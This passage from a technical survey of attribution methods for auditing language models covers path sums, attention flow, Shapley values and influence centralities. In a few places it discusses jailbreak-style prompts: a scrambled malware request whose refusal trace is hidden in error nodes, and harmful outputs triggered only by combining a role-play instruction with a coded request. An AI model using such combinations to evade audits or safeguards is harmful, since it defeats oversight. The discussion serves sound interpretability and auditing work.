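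We could keep the signs and still scale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. The output $y$ would then get a share of 3/0.5 = 6 from $h_1$ and −2.5/0.5 = −5 from $h_2$. The shares of the three inputs would be 0, 2 and −1. Multiplying them by $y$ gives the correct values of 0, 1 and −0.5. But the shares grow without limit as $y$ approaches 0, so a small error in one edge could change the result completely.

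*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces signed credit back through attention and MLPs. The method limits how small the denominators can get, so that contributions that nearly cancel don't inflate the credit. It keeps the signs so that suppression isn't mistaken for promotion.

In GPT-2 small, the method gave the most credit to the right name on 97 of 100 prompts like the one about John and Mary. The first mention of the repeated name also kept strong credit, but the second mention, which triggers the mechanism that suppresses the name, did not. This difference was absent when the sentence had three different names.

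A signed path sum multiplies the weights $w_{s\to t}$ along each path, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the activation of the first node, so it needs no division. In an attribution graph, it predicts the effect of removing a node, provided that no feature crosses its threshold and attention stays the same. An auditor can compute it alongside the influence score. A node with high influence but a signed sum near 0 probably acts through paths whose effects cancel.

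### The case for normalizing

Absolute values and scaling help when paths are long. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the text that a model writes. Their method, CAGE, uses sentences as nodes and draws edges to each generated sentence from the prompt and from earlier generated sentences. Without these edges, generated words such as "Sure, here are the steps" can get credit for the text that follows them. CAGE helps by passing that credit on to the parts of the prompt that led to those words.

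Any attribution method can supply the edge weights. CAGE sets negative weights to 0, scales the weights into each sentence to sum to 1, and uses the same formula for $B$. Without these steps, the weights can explode or cancel. A path of ten edges, each with a weight of 1.5, has a weight of about 58. If the edge weights are −1.5, the sign flips with every sentence. Walker and Ewetz show examples in which such values hide the influence of the prompt sentences that mattered.

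A test on 100 questions that require several facts evaluates the two steps separately. It hides the highest-scoring prompt sentences one by one and records how the probability of the original output falls. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better. "Direct only" excludes influence through earlier generated sentences.

| Model and edge weights | Direct only | CAGE | Without scaling | Without scaling, signs kept |
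|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, sentence removal | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 14B, sentence removal | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Scaling clearly helped when the edge weights came from removing sentences. Without it, the graph in the larger model was no better than direct influence. When the weights came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, scaling made almost no difference. The 8B model did slightly better without it, and the result for the 14B model was 0.332 either way. Walker and Ewetz call both steps essential, but their results support this for only one of the two types of edge weight. Discarding the signs contributed little in any row.

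The instability also depends on what the edges measure. When CAGE removes sentences, each edge measures how much a log-probability falls, and these drops need not add up to a fixed total. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature add up to its actual input, so the signed path sums from all tokens and error nodes add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. Individual sums can still be large and cancel each other out, but their total can't explode as it can in CAGE.

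### Why the model attended there

Influence scores miss any influence that the graph leaves out, however signs are treated. The largest omission comes from freezing the attention weights, which Ameisen and colleagues found made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt", which is how an induction head works. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but doesn't show why the model chose B over A or C.

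Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that reads and the vector at the position it reads from. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

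Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and vector of feature $i$ at the reading position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of feature $j$ at the other position, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix of the head. A large positive term means that the two features together increase the head's attention to the other position.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of possible sequences of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore use features of the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. The influence then has to pass through the original MLPs, so it is no longer exactly linear.

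In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to option B because of features that mark a correct answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

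The method also found mechanisms that the researchers hadn't expected. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features on the word "banana" contribute to both answers, but different heads carry them. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour matches and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input that determines where these heads attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would not show this effect of the colour.

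Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores, but softmax then normalizes those scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token partly because others scored low. An auditor still has to look for such effects by hand. Backup heads, which adjust when other heads are changed, are another complication. In the Aunt Sally experiment, the researchers had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting.

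### Suppressed features and error nodes

An attribution graph normally contains only active features, but a feature's inactivity can also explain an output. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. If the model invents facts about someone, an auditor needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. The same problem could arise with a harmful answer if part of the prompt suppressed the features that normally cause a refusal.

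To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and included features that were active on either prompt. An auditor could do the same with a harmful request the model answered and a similar one it refused.

Mazur and colleagues can trace an inactive feature directly, because they explain its input before the threshold. In one of their graphs, a feature that responds to the word "dog" has negative edges to features for cats. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 images, and suppressing only the dog features produced one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36 percent of the images. The interventions also differed in strength, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this feature, but it suggests that the negative edges matter. An influence score that sets them to 0 would ignore this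 route.

Contributions can also cancel across positions in these graphs. To keep the graphs small, Mazur and colleagues sum a feature's contributions over all positions in the image or text before calculating influence. If a feature contributes positively to the target at one position and negatively at another, its combined edge can be close to 0, and pruning may remove it.

Error nodes contain everything the transcoder failed to predict. In the graphs of Mazur and colleagues, these nodes accounted for 30 percent of the input to image features, while other features accounted for only 46 percent. Graphs for text features were much more complete, with 84 percent of the input coming from other features.

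The share can also rise when the model changes. Friedman and Song kept the original transcoder after editing a fact in the model, and on prompts about that fact the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so an auditor who reported completeness alone would miss most of the damage. A similar loss seems likely if an auditor analyzes a fine-tuned model with a transcoder made for the model before fine-tuning.

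Unusual prompts cause the same problem without any change to the model. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware, with part of the request in scrambled letters, and the model refused. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use prompts like this one, so the problem is a serious limitation for audits.

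The graph still records the layer and token position of each error node. An auditor could replace the MLP's output there and see whether the refusal disappears, but this wouldn't show which concept in the scrambled text triggered it.

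## Flow measures: maximum flow and Shapley Flow

Path sums use an edge weight as a multiplier, while flow measures treat it as a limit on how much can pass. Abnar and Zuidema proposed a flow measure called attention flow alongside rollout. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that its scores are Shapley values. That would give an auditor the guarantees of the Shapley value without running the model on every subset of tokens. But their argument applies equally well to any list of scores, including random ones.

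### Limits instead of multipliers

Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, but the weights become capacities $c$. A flow $f$ assigns an amount to each edge. No amount may exceed the edge's capacity, and every node $w$ between the token and the output must pass on exactly what it receives:

$$0 \le f(u,v) \le c(u,v), \qquad \sum_u f(u,w) = \sum_v f(w,v)$$

The token's score is its maximum flow, the largest total that can reach the output under these rules. Abnar and Zuidema calculate it separately for each token.

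A single path can carry only as much as its smallest edge allows. Suppose the only path from "key" has three edges of weight 0.5, while the only path from "cabinets" has edges of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying the weights gives 0.125 for "key" and 0.162 for "cabinets", but their maximum flows are 0.5 and 0.2, so the ranking reverses. Flow also doesn't decrease with depth. A path of twelve edges, each with weight 0.5, has a product of about 0.0002 but still carries 0.5. When paths share an edge, their combined flow through it can't exceed its capacity, so we can't just add up what each could carry alone.

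Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads credit over a set of heavily attended tokens, while rollout makes sharper distinctions. In their verb test, flow predicted the effect of replacing a token about as well as rollout did, with a correlation of 0.70. Flow agreed better with input gradients, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.54 for rollout.

Maximum flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps and flow $d^2n^4$. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 32 million steps for rollout and $10^{15}$ for flow. *FlowPrune* reduces the computation by pruning the graph first.

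Capacities have no sign, so maximum flow gives the same kind of wrong result as the influence score on the network where the two routes from $x_1$ to $y$ cancel. If each edge's capacity is the absolute value of the amount on it, $x_1$ scores 4, $x_2$ scores 1 and $x_3$ scores 0.5.

### Models that read from left to right

The causal mask favours early tokens under flow too, though less than under rollout. These are the maximum flows to the last position in the earlier example of three tokens with evenly spread attention:

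| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The third token has only one path, straight up its own position, so its score never changes. Earlier tokens gain paths with each layer until the edges into the last position are full. After twelve layers, maximum flow gives the first token 40 percent of the total, compared with 94 percent under rollout.

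*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to models that generate text. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, the first token contributed the most regardless of the input. To correct for position, the paper requires that all tokens score the same if all capacities are equal. With equal capacities and two or more layers, a token's flow is proportional to the number of positions from that token to the one making the prediction, so dividing by this number would meet the requirement. But the divisor printed in the paper simplifies to the same number for every token, so it can't change their ranking.

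Even the right divisor would not remove the bias from real attention graphs. Softmax makes the weights into each position sum to 1, so positions that attend to fewer tokens have larger weights. In the three-token example, dividing the last row of the table by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, which shifts the bias to the last token.

An example from Metzger and colleagues shows how flow can mislead an auditor. A RoBERTa model rated the sentence "John is a good killer" as negative. Adding a smiling emoji raised the probability of a positive rating from 0.8 percent to 59 percent, but flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little credit. When the researchers calculated flow for each head separately, all of it went to the emoji in some heads, so averaging over heads had hidden the token that changed the rating.

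### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game whose players are tokens in the same layer. They calculate one maximum flow for the whole graph and let $f_i$ be the amount that leaves token $i$. The payoff of a set of tokens is the amount that flows through them:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i$$

Removing token $i$ lowers the payoff by $f_i$, whichever other tokens are present. Its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of adding the tokens, is therefore $f_i$.

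The calculation is correct, but the conclusion isn't specific to flow. A game is called additive if its payoff is a sum of fixed amounts, and any list of numbers is the Shapley value of some additive game. For example, if we assign 0.7 to "key" and 0.3 to "cabinets" at random and define the payoff of a set as the sum of its numbers, the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3.

In the same paper, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim to prove that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless all players receive equal attention. That proof uses a different rule for removing a token, in which the other tokens redistribute the attention they gave it, so the total stays the same. Under this rule, an input token that receives attention but gives none contributes nothing, so its Shapley value would have to be 0. If they had frozen the attention weights as they froze the flow, the attention weights would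 have been Shapley values too. They also reject leave-one-out scores, although removing a token in their flow game lowers the payoff by exactly its Shapley value.

Metzger and colleagues object that removing one token can change how much flow the others can send. Suppose two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to the same node, and that node's only outgoing edge also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, and together they can send only 0.5. If we recalculate the flow for every subset of tokens, this is the OR case again, and each token has a Shapley value of 0.25. A single maximum flow may give one token 0.5 and the other 0, although the two are interchangeable.

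Their own version calculates a separate maximum flow for each token and defines the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of their flows. This game is also additive, and they call its link to Shapley values trivial. The scores in the example are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to twice what the graph can carry.

Recalculating the flow for every subset would produce meaningful Shapley values, but it would require the exponential computation that attention flow was supposed to avoid. Eggen and colleagues met a similar trade-off when they built games from the products of attention weights and gradients. The Shapley formula reduced to an easily computed expression when the payoff was linear in these products, but not when the payoff took a maximum.

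Even recalculated values would describe the graph, not the model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model has already extracted all the token's information about the answer. But the null player axiom supports only the conclusion that the token adds nothing to the flow. The token could still affect the logit, which also depends on the MLPs and on what each head copies.

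### More than one maximum flow

Suppose two inputs each feed a node through an edge of capacity 1, and the node's only outgoing edge also has capacity 1. The inputs can send (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1/2, 1/2), all of which are maximum flows. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's scores are therefore undefined until someone chooses one of these flows. Calculating the maximum flow separately for each token avoids the problem because its value is a single number, even if many flows achieve it.

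Azarkhalili and Libbrecht showed that the choice matters in practice. They built each attention graph twice, first with edges running from the tokens to the output and then in reverse. The maximum flow value was the same, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. An auditor could therefore get a different attribution just by reversing the edges.

Their repair, Generalized Attention Flow, adds a penalty called a log barrier. For a small positive number $\mu$, it maximizes

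$$|f| + \mu \sum_{e} \bigl[\log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e)\bigr]$$

where $|f|$ is the total flow and $f_e$ and $c_e$ are the flow and capacity of edge $e$. The logarithms fall without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, so the method avoids extreme splits, and exactly one flow is best. In the example, both inputs send the same amount, which approaches 1/2 as $\mu$ approaches 0. With the barrier, both versions of the graph gave the same scores.

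Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also state that the repaired scores are Shapley values, but their proof again uses a flow that is calculated once and held fixed, so it shows only that the scores add up to the total flow they came from. If the second input's capacity rises from 1 to 3, for example, either input alone can still fill the outgoing edge, so the Shapley values with recalculated flows remain 1/2 and 1/2. In a graph with only these three edges, however, the barrier's split changes to about 0.37 and 0.63.

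The benchmarks support the method better. The table compares its strongest version, which uses attention multiplied by its gradient as the capacities, with the best of 11 older methods on each dataset. The numbers are again average drops in the model's confidence, which should be large after masking the top-ranked tokens and small after masking the bottom-ranked ones.

| Dataset | Top masked: flow | Top masked: best older | Bottom masked: flow | Bottom masked: best older |
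|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.427 | 0.405 | 0.084 | 0.143 |
| IMDB | 0.498 | 0.371 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Yelp | 0.429 | 0.443 | 0.121 | 0.103 |
| Amazon | 0.439 | 0.434 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| AG News | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.037 | 0.049 |

Flow did best in both tests on every dataset except Yelp, though its lead in the first test was large only on IMDB. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typing errors in the reviews. Measured by the classifier's F1 score after masking the top tokens, this version beat all 11 older methods only on IMDB.

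Much of the advantage probably comes from the gradients. On IMDB, flow with attention weights alone came last of the 14 methods in the first test, while capacities based on gradients alone scored 0.491, close to the 0.498 for the product of the two. The paper doesn't compare maximum flow with a path sum using the product as edge weights for both, so the results don't show that maximum flow itself helps. The later *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) applies PageRank to a graph built from attention weights and their gradients.

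Conservation doesn't require a maximum flow either. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) points out that much of the attention in a model's reasoning goes to filler words and abandoned ideas that never contribute to the answer. It reweights the edges like a Doob transform from probability theory, which multiplies the weight $w(u,v)$ by $h(v)/h(u)$, where $h$ is a node's path sum to the target. Each node then passes on everything it receives, in fixed proportions and only along routes that reach the answer, so there is no need to choose between equally good flows.

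### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) uses "flow" for credit that moves along the edges of a causal graph. The edges have no capacities. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, the rain, a sprinkler and the pavement's wetness. The season affects the prediction only through the other inputs. If we vary each input independently, the season scores 0. A method that respects the causal order gives the season all the credit and the sprinkler none. Shapley Flow credits edges instead, so the edge from the season to the sprinkler and the edge leaving the sprinkler can both have a score.

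Shapley Flow starts with every node at its value for a baseline input and switches the edges on in sequence. An edge that is still off delivers the old value of its source. When an edge comes on, its target recalculates its value and immediately passes it along its outgoing edges, one after another, until the change reaches the output. Every edge on the completed path gets credit for the resulting change in the output. The final credit for each edge is its average over all the orders in which each node could use its outgoing edges.

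A boundary, or cut, divides the graph into a part with the inputs and a part with the output. The efficiency axiom requires the credits of the edges that cross any boundary to add up to the total change in output. Boundary consistency requires an edge that crosses two boundaries to have the same credit for both. Otherwise, describing the later part of a model in more detail would change the credit of earlier edges, even though the model was the same. Together, the two axioms imply that the credit entering an intermediate node equals the credit leaving it.

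Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms together with linearity and a version of the null player axiom for edges. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes several other ways to extend Shapley values to causal graphs, so the theorem establishes Shapley Flow as the right choice only for someone who accepts all of these axioms.

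The network with cancelling routes shows the advantage over maximum flow. All inputs are 1, the baseline is 0, and $y = h_1 - h_2 = 0.5$:

| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 2 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | −2 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 1 |
| $x_3$ to $h_2$ | −0.5 |
| $h_1$ to $y$ | 3 |
| $h_2$ to $y$ | −2.5 |

The first four credits add up to 0.5, and so do the last two. An auditor can see that $x_1$ acts strongly on each hidden unit but has no overall effect. Because this network is linear, every order gives the same result, and each credit is a signed path sum. The order matters in the OR case, where averaging gives each input's edge a credit of 1/2.

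Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a model that predicts survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements. For one person, a variant of Shapley values that follows correlations in the data gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older were protective. A second variant gave 0.16, and a third, which ignores indirect effects, gave 0.10. Shapley Flow showed that age acted partly through blood pressure, which explains why the third score was lower than the second.

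### Applying it to a model's layers

Shapley Flow requires a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues drew theirs by hand and call it an oversimplification, but an auditor of a neural network knows its internal graph and every function in it exactly. To apply Shapley Flow there, the baseline input would have to match the prompt position by position, so that every node has an old and a new value. The software would also have to give a component the new value from one source and the old value from another, as path patching does.

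The main obstacle is the number of paths. A network with six layers of ten units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, has a million paths to the output. Each ordering includes all of them, so sampling 10,000 orderings, as Wang and colleagues did, would require ten billion updates of the output for this small network.

Boundary consistency lets an auditor reduce the computation by stopping at some layer and treating everything after it as one function, without changing the credit of earlier edges. Suppose the units are 20 sentences in the prompt and the 12 heads of one layer. Each sentence has a path through each head and one that bypasses them all, which makes 260 paths, so 1,000 orderings would take 260,000 partial runs of the model. The total for each sentence would be its ordinary Shapley value, because the sentences don't cause one another within the network. The extra runs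 would show how that value divides among the heads.

A head's credit includes everything the head merely passes on, so it doesn't measure only what the head itself contributes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a late train A that delays train B, which then delays train C. We can ask how late C would have been if B had been on time, or if B had added nothing to the delay it inherited from A. Shapley Flow credits B with the inherited delay as well as any delay B added.

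Janzing and colleagues propose measuring only what each node adds through its own random noise. In a network without randomness, the inputs determine the value of every hidden unit, so this measure would give all hidden units a score of 0. Shapley Flow is therefore more useful for finding a component that carried the harmful influence. However, the credit it gives a head overlaps with the credit it gives the sentence that head read from, so an auditor should not add the two.

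## Centralities for spreading processes

Path sums and flows both move an amount along the edges of a graph. Spreading measures come from models of rumours and epidemics, in which a node is either active or inactive and can activate its neighbours. In some of these models, a node becomes active only when several others are active together. A path sum or a flow can't express this with edge weights alone. One theorem about spreading processes also seems well suited to neural networks, because it shows that all such processes can be built from layered graphs.

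### From a seed set to a score

A spreading process starts from a seed set of active nodes. In the independent cascade model, each newly active node gets one chance to activate each inactive node its edges lead to, and it succeeds with the probability assigned to that edge. The process stops when a step activates no new nodes. The influence spread $\sigma(S)$ of a seed set $S$ is the expected number of active nodes at the end, including the seeds.

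If the weights in a layered graph are probabilities of this kind, the path sum from a token to the output is the expected number of paths on which every edge works. The token activates the output if at least one such path exists. With two separate paths of two edges each, and a probability of 0.5 on every edge, the path sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the probability of activation is $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 0.44$. The second path adds less than 0.25 to this probability because the first path may already have activated the output.

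*Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) defines two centralities from the influence spread $\sigma$. The single-node influence of a node $v$ is $\sigma(\{v\})$, the spread when $v$ is the only seed. The Shapley centrality of $v$ is its Shapley value under $\sigma$, which is the expected spread $v$ adds when nodes join the seed set in random order.

For independent cascades, Shapley centrality has a simple form. Suppose we draw in advance which edges will work, then add nodes to the seeds in random order. A target node becomes active as soon as any node with a working path to it joins the seeds, so the first such node gets all the credit. If seven nodes have a working path to the target (counting the target itself), each is equally likely to come first and gets 1/7 of the credit on average, however many working paths it has. Chen and Teng estimate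 the scores by repeating this draw many times with random targets.

The two centralities can disagree even in a three-node graph. Suppose a central node activates each of two outer nodes with probability 0.5, and each outer node activates the centre with probability 0.6. The centre has the higher single-node influence, 2 against 1.9, but the lower Shapley centrality, 0.92 against 1.04, because outer nodes that join before it will probably have activated it already.

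In most of Chen and Teng's tests on real networks, single-node influence and Shapley centrality gave similar rankings. The exception was a network of 654,628 researchers with activation probabilities based on PageRank. The researcher with the greatest single-node influence would activate about 95,000 people but ranked below 2,100th by Shapley centrality. Many researchers could reach the same large group, so almost any of them could replace another.

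### When the output needs two causes

Suppose that node $c$ becomes active only if $a$ and $b$ are both active, and that $c$ can't activate anything. Any single seed activates only itself, so all three nodes have a single-node influence of 1. Shapley centrality averages the number of active nodes that each node adds over the six possible orders of adding seeds. Node $a$ adds two in the order $b, a, c$, because it completes the pair, and one in each of the other five orders, so it scores 7/6. By symmetry, $b$ also scores 7/6. Node $c$ adds nothing in the two orders where it comes last and one in each of the other four, so it scores 2/3.

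Single-node influence ranks $a$ and $b$ no higher than $c$, although only $a$ and $b$ influence anything. Chen and Teng conclude that this measure can be problematic for processes with thresholds.

Both scores count every active node equally, but an auditor cares about one output. Chen and Teng also describe a version with node weights, so we can give $c$ a weight of 1 and the others 0. The Shapley centralities become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The output gets most of the credit for its own activation because it can be a seed too. If we allow only $a$ and $b$ as seeds, we get back the AND case of two suspicious instructions in a prompt:

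| | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|
| Single-node influence | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Single-node influence measures whether a unit would have been enough by itself, while the Shapley value measures each unit's share of the effect. If a model produces something harmful only when a prompt combines a role-play instruction with a coded request, an auditor who tests each part alone will find no problem with either.

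Searches for circuits, the small subgraphs that perform a task, have the same weakness. Chen, Yang and colleagues show this for a greedy search that uses denoising, which restores one component at a time in a corrupted run. Restoring $a$ alone does not change the output, so the search discards $a$ but leaves its value restored. Restoring $b$ then changes the output, and the search returns only $b$. If it had tested $b$ first, it would have returned only $a$.

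### What the axioms require

Chen and Teng characterize both centralities by axioms. In the table, a sink is a node that can't activate any other node.

| Axiom | Requirement | Single-node influence | Shapley centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Renaming the nodes changes no score | yes | yes |
| Bayesian | If chance decides which of several processes runs, a node's score is the average of its scores in them, weighted by their probabilities | yes | yes |
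| Independence of Sink Nodes | Removing one sink doesn't change the score of another | yes | yes |
| Normalization | The scores add up to the number of nodes | no | yes |
| Bargaining with Critical Sets | If all $r$ other nodes must be active to activate a node, that node scores $r/(r+1)$ | no | yes |
| Uniform Sink Nodes | Every sink scores 1 | yes | no |
| Critical Nodes | If several nodes must all be active to activate a target set, each of them scores 1; if one node is enough, it scores the size of the set, including itself | yes | no |

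Shapley centrality is the only measure that satisfies the first five axioms. Single-node influence is the only one that satisfies the Bayesian axiom and the last two.

The value $r/(r+1)$ comes from John Nash's bargaining model. The $r$ necessary nodes get credit for activating themselves, which leaves one unit of credit to divide between them and the node they activate. Since the group gets nothing extra unless all its members cooperate, its bargaining weight is only $1/r$, and the activated node receives $r/(r+1)$ of the unit. This division is odd for an audit, because an output that needs ten components gets 10/11 of the credit and each component gets 1/110. When only the components can be seeds, each gets 1/10, which is easier to defend.

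Normalization makes Shapley centrality a measure of how hard a node is to replace. Chen and Teng compare a connected group of ten nodes with one of three, where every edge always transmits influence in both directions. Each node has a single-node influence of 10 in the larger group and 3 in the smaller one, but a Shapley centrality of 1 in both. A node in the larger group activates more nodes, but any of the other nine could activate the same group.

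### Building processes from layered graphs

These axioms cover only the seeds and the nodes active at the end. *A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* (Chen, Teng and Zhang, 2018) also includes the steps in between. Its influence profile gives the probability of each possible sequence of activations for every seed set, where a node stays active once activated.

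Chen, Teng and Zhang then prove that the profiles of a family of simple graphs, which they call layered graphs, form a basis, so every influence profile can be written in exactly one way as a linear combination of layered-graph profiles. To make a layered graph, we choose some groups of nodes, put the groups in order, and draw an edge from every node in one group to every node in the next. All remaining nodes have no edges. The spread is deterministic, and at each step active nodes activate every node their edges lead to.

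The numbers can be negative, as the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows. If $[a,b \to c]$ is the layered graph in which both $a$ and $b$ have an edge to $c$, then

$$\text{AND} = [a \to c] + [b \to c] - [a,b \to c]$$

When $a$ is the only seed, $c$ becomes active in $[a \to c]$ and in $[a,b \to c]$, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. When $a$ and $b$ are both seeds, $c$ becomes active in all three graphs, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The centralities follow the same formula:

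| Process | Single-node influence of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Shapley centrality of $a$, $b$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $[a \to c]$ | 2, 1, 1 | 3/2, 1, 1/2 |
| $[b \to c]$ | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3/2, 1/2 |
| $[a,b \to c]$ | 2, 2, 1 | 4/3, 4/3, 1/3 |
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | 7/6, 7/6, 2/3 |

If a centrality satisfies the Bayesian axiom, we can calculate its value for every spreading process from its values on layered graphs, including the empty graph where nothing spreads. In a later version of the work, *A Graph-Theoretical Basis of Stochastic-Cascading Network Influence*, this result needs only the Bayesian axiom. A second result also uses the anonymity axiom. It shows that each centrality that depends on a node's distances to the others has exactly one extension from graphs to spreading processes that satisfies both axioms.

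The theorem doesn't help us choose among them. On the chain $a \to b \to c$, node $a$ scores 1 if we count direct neighbours, 3/2 under harmonic centrality, and 3 if we count all the nodes it can reach, including itself. All three measures have extensions that satisfy both axioms. PageRank depends on more than distances, and Chen, Teng and Zhang leave its extension as an open question.

### Does the theorem apply to a neural network?

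A transformer is a layered graph in a different sense from those in the theorem, because its edges have weights. In the theorem's layered graphs, nodes in the same layer have the same connections, so swapping two of them leaves the graph unchanged and, by Anonymity, their scores must be equal. If we treated a model as one of these graphs, all the tokens in a prompt would get the same score. Tokens can get different scores only if we combine many layered graphs, and there are more than 200 million of these on just ten nodes.

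The auditor would first have to turn the model into a spreading process by deciding when a unit counts as active. This choice can create an AND or OR gate that isn't in the model. Suppose each of two instructions adds 2 to a logit that starts at 0. If the output counts as active above 3, it needs both instructions, and each has a single-node influence of 0. If it counts as active above 1, either instruction is enough, and each has a single-node influence of 1. The model itself only adds the two effects. Such sums seem to matter in practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, gates whose inputs add up contributed significantly more to the output than AND or OR gates.

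The theorem can accommodate inhibition. Suppose that $a$ is a harmful request and $b$ an instruction that blocks it, so the output $c$ becomes active if $a$ is a seed and $b$ is not. An influence profile can represent this because it lists every seed set separately, and the process equals $[a,b \to c] - [b \to c]$ plus the empty graph. The scores are harder to interpret, because the Shapley centralities are 4/3 for $a$ and 5/6 for both $b$ and $c$, which gives the blocking instruction the same positive score as the output it prevents. If we count only the output and allow only $a$ and $b$ as seeds, the scores are 1/2 for $a$ and −1/2 for $b$, which correctly reflects that $b$ blocks the output.

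A spreading process can't represent a node that becomes active and is later switched off. The running value of a logit can rise above the threshold and fall back below it, for example if a head in layer 10 raises it and an MLP in layer 20 lowers it. Using a separate node for each layer avoids the problem, but the values still have to be reduced to active or inactive.

An auditor has little reason to make this conversion, because Shapley's original theorem already proves that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom. The theorem holds for any payoff that assigns a number to each set of units, so it covers logits that rise or fall by any amount.

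### Averaging over prompts

The Bayesian axiom is useful even without the rest of the theory. If an auditor draws prompts at random from a collection, each prompt corresponds to one process in a mixture. Because the Shapley value is linear, a component's average score over the prompts equals its score for the average payoff.

Scores lose this property when we convert them to percentages. Suppose two heads score 1 and 1 on one prompt, and 8 and 0 on another. Averaging the percentages gives the heads 75 and 25 percent, but their shares of the total score are 90 and 10 percent. Chen and Teng point out that single-node influence also stops satisfying the Bayesian axiom if we rescale it to a fixed total. It is therefore better to average the raw scores before converting them to percentages.

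The axiom also requires every process in the mixture to have the same nodes. Heads and neurons meet this condition, but tokens usually don't, because the fifth token of one prompt doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another. An auditor could instead average over roles such as "system instruction" and "retrieved document".

Even with the same nodes, an average over prompts can describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use on any single prompt. If head A causes a harmful output on half the prompts and head B on the other half, each gets half the credit, which wrongly suggests that both contribute every time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested for this by finding separate circuits for variants of the same task, with 600 prompts per variant. A circuit found on one variant often failed on another. In some pairs, neither circuit explained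 the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts.

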